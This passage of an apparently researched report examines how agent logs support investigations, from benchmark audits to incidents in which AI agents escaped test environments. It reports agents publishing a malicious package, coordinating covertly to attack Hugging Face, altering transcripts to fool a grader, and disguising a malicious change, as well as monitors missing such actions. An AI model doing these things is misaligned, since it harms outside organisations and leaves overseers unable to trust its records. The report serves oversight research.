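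Programming is unusually easy to check because it leaves files, test results and a history of changes, and a developer who doubts a report can run the program. Yang and colleagues' cases depended on users who made such checks. If an agent summarises fifty interviews or recommends a supplier, the client may have no quick way to notice an error. A similar collection of complaints about such work would therefore contain fewer false reports, even if agents made more of them.

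The measures would also change meaning. An agent drafting a contract might read two documents and write one, and a short report could mention all three actions. Omission would then be zero, even though most of the work was deciding what the contract should contain, and the log might have no tool call for those decisions.

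## What investigators have established from logs

The field studies used logs mainly to check what agents had told their users. Investigators also use logs to learn things that a final result doesn't show, such as whether a test was fair or whether a model did something nobody asked for. Some of their findings would have been very hard to reach without logs.

### Faults in an airline test

Benchmarks for AI agents usually report only whether the agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody can interpret such a score without reading the logs. Their main example is the airline part of tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that Advani used. The agent must follow the airline's written policy while handling a simulated customer's bookings.

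Thirteen models attempted each of the 50 tasks five times, and a task counted only if the model succeeded every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would meet this standard only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no model passed, and for tasks on which the more capable models did worse. Two AI models then read the prompt, log, agent's answer and answer key for each failed run and judged whether a flaw in the benchmark had caused the failure. Finally, the researchers checked by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there was an error in the database, a tool or the grading. For example, one tool meant to upgrade a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

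When the researchers excluded these 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models had passed an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained, so they had passed an average of only 0.4 of the faulty tasks.

The search started with tasks that models failed, so excluding some of them would have raised the score even if they were only difficult, not faulty. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were on Kirgis and colleagues' list, which is good evidence that most of the faults are real.

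The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well overall, but when customers kept pushing for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy.

Other audits that Kirgis and colleagues review have found scores that were too high, for reasons visible only in the logs. Web-browsing agents came across the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents found the fix for a bug in a later version of the same project.

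### What a log reader needs

Kirgis and colleagues propose, among other rules, that a log must contain the essential parts of the run. To decide whether an agent cheated, a reader needs all the instructions it received, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. To find out whether a behaviour is associated with success, a reader needs the outcome of every run. Kirgis and colleagues write that these conditions sound intuitive, but that in practice failure to meet them often blocks a log analysis.

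The airline audit shows why the rule matters. Many of the faults were conflicts between the agent's actions and the policy or answer key, so a list of tool calls would not have revealed them. The GitHub job logs described earlier would not satisfy the rule, because the prompt appears in them only as a file path.

Most logs are too long and too numerous for people to read, so AI models do much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the model reading a log is as fallible as the agent that produced it, and so will make the same kinds of errors. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. They also point out that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests, and they claim only that it provides useful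 evidence, not that it solves evaluation.

In the audit, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but also 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and nine sound ones. The models were useful for making a shortlist, but the audit would have thrown out many sound tasks if nobody had checked the flags.

False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a reader with GPT-5's error rates searched 10,000 sessions for a behaviour that occurred in 100 of them. It would flag 92 of the 100 and about 4,750 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged sessions would be real cases. A narrower question than "is this task faulty?" would probably produce fewer false alarms, but a company would need to measure that before relying on the results.

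### What an agent treated as settled

A reader of a log still has to work out what it supports. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* by breaking the user's goal into separate requirements and asking three questions about each one at every step.

1. Did the agent's next action imply that it considered the requirement settled?
2. Does the agent's own text, such as its reasoning or the inputs it gave to tools, support the requirement?
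3. Does anything that came back from the environment, such as a tool result, support it?

A language model proposes answers to three yes-or-no questions, and every "yes" must point to a particular place in the trace. The method sorts the eight possible combinations of answers into consistent cases and mismatches.

| Did the agent act as if the requirement was settled? | Does the trace support it? | Classification |
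|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, in the agent's text, the tool results or both | Consistent |
| No | No | Consistent, and the requirement is still open |
| Yes | No | Mismatch: the agent moved on without support |
| No | Yes | Mismatch: the agent had support but carried on as if it did not |

In the date-test example, the agent finished as if it had confirmed that nothing else was broken, but it had run only one test. The method should therefore report a mismatch, which is more informative than a verdict of success or failure because it identifies the requirement and the step involved.

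The method is too lenient toward agents. If the agent had written in its reasoning that the other tests were unaffected, the requirement would count as consistent. The label would show that the only support was the agent's own text, so a careful reader could discount it. But a tool result counts as outside evidence even if it came from a script the agent wrote to print "40 tests passed".

Vineis and colleagues assume the trace contains enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and they do not judge whether its final answer was correct. Their report would therefore not include the replacement of the second package in the date-test example.

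The same difficulty arises in *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), although its system does judge correctness. The system scores ten aspects of a run, and every evaluator uses only the recorded trace. If a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent tells the user $1,000, the trace is enough to expose the error, but if the tool itself returns the wrong fare, an evaluator needs to know the right one. AgentAudit can check this because its tasks take place in simulated worlds and the trace includes the true values, which the agent never receives.

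A real travel agency has no such list of true values. Even in the simulation, all ten evaluators would miss any event the logger missed. Anyone using a trace-only method on real work therefore needs another source for whatever the trace omits, such as an independent recorder, another organisation's records or customer complaints.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during exercises that asked them to break into fictional companies.

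Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had known that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, perhaps nobody would have connected these events with an AI model.

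However, the transcripts had been available for months. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why OpenAI or any other leading lab would not monitor its agents' logs constantly.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. According to a much longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, an AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and overlooked the group that contained this incident. Staff found that group in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator.

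Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan. A scan with a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find.

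Investigators used the transcripts to establish much of what the models did and in what order. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the internet at about action 30, soon decided to publish a malicious software package in a public repository, and succeeded at about action 1,400. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website, which shows that it had noticed.

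Other facts were outside the transcripts. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which a record of the model's session would be very unlikely to include. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages, but Mythos 5 treated them as part of the exercise, so its description did not help identify their owners.

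Harm was especially hard to judge. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the incident involving an internal research model. The monitor flagged the run only where the model had noticed and written about the harm. Anthropic suggests this may be because it is hard to tell "from the transcript alone" that any harm occurred.

On 10 September Anthropic corrected its published account. It changed the time the package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one. The second error is surprising because the transcript recorded the model's actions, but people can misread a long log even when it contains the answer.

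### A false statement in the prompt

All the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. The logs recorded this statement accurately, but the statement was false. Whoever wrote the prompts had described what Hollnagel calls the World-as-Imagined, the conditions they assumed the work would take place in.

The statement affected how several later readers understood the session, starting with the model itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and explained away signs that it was not.

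Anthropic's investigators read the logs next. In July they wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September they withdrew the claim about belief and acknowledged that the model's own statements had not been enough to support it.

The investigators changed their minds partly because of experiments with the model. They showed each tool result from the session, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The comparison is uneven, since the copies were answering a direct question and the 1% counts only unprompted remarks. But it suggests that the evidence was recognisable and that the context affected how the model read it.

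In a second, more convincing experiment, the investigators returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. So the model's written belief that it was in a simulation explains little of its behaviour. However, a single line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package there.

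Anthropic did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. It examined the model's internal activity and found only weak hints of unstated doubts, which it considers inconclusive.

The last reader, an automated monitor, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning text and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor succeeded only because it could read the model's reasoning. It would make sense to run a monitor with and without the reasoning and look at any session where the results differ.

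A false prompt does not fully explain this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### One session and what usually happens

The research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. In July Anthropic found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop by itself, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

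The September experiments made the stop look more like luck. When the investigators restarted the model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed away in only 5.5% of attempts. The transcript accurately recorded that the model stopped, but it could not show how unusual that was. Anthropic adds that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still be likely to stop eventually, unless its decisions tend to go the same way each time.

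Outsiders cannot run these experiments without access to the model, but they can read the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published. In September, Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Checking transcripts against messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave messages for one another, and how about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

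OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This search could easily miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. METR revised and expanded its report considerably as a result.

METR used the messages to test how complete the transcripts were. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing small parts, some because the agent's machine had reset and others because the record ended early.

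This is a rare estimate, from a real incident, of *c*, the chance that a log contains an event that happened. It is approximate, since a true share of 90% would usually produce between 84 and 96 matches in a sample of 100. It also applies only to messages, because METR had no second record of the agents' other actions.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed these times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Its charts of how the attack developed are therefore partly estimates, as stated in the captions.

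More troublingly, some agents had changed what the transcripts recorded. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, a recorded tool call differed from the one that had run. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no larger or subtler alterations but could not rule them out, since a successful one might leave no sign in the transcript.

This weakens the argument that logs can be trusted because the scaffold writes the entries, although the argument still holds for ordinary sessions. These agents had a reason to interfere, since they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but a company that does grade agents by their logs would give them the same incentive.

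### Readers who take the agent's side

METR's investigators could not read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

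The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it in a short note as something harmless. The record stored this false note accurately, but the reading agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second reading agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious.

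GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

This experience qualifies Kirgis and colleagues' reply to their critics. They had models look for one specified fault in a single conversation, with an answer key, and people could check all 50 tasks. METR needed an account of what hundreds of agents had done together and why, and it could check only a small part of the result. Even so, METR could not have investigated this much material in six days without AI readers.

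METR's findings also cover only part of the incident, and OpenAI set the dates they cover. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's account. To confirm it, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* relies partly on outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who validated key findings.

### Logs that nobody investigates

These investigations started because somebody had a reason to look. Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the fourth incident while preparing records for someone else. Such cases can prove that a log was incomplete or misleading, and sometimes explain how, but they can't show how often this happens in sessions nobody investigates.

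The number of known cases could be misleading in either direction. Serious incidents attract more attention than ordinary work, and may involve unusual pressure on the logs, as the altered transcripts did. But if a log omits the only sign of a problem, nobody has a reason to investigate.

A gap in logs can easily go unnoticed. In February 2026, the audit logs for OpenAI's developer platform lost events because OpenAI had moved part of the platform to a new service without a setting the logs needed. A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events. It discovered the problem when a customer reported it. The lost events came from audit logs, not agent transcripts, but an agent's telemetry could fail in the same way.

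Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, far more than an ordinary case study covers, but it was looking for models that had reached the internet, not for faulty records. To estimate how often logs mislead, researchers would have to choose ordinary sessions at random, record them independently and compare each log with the independent record. Dai and colleagues did this for short, prepared coding tasks, but none of the field studies did it for real sessions.
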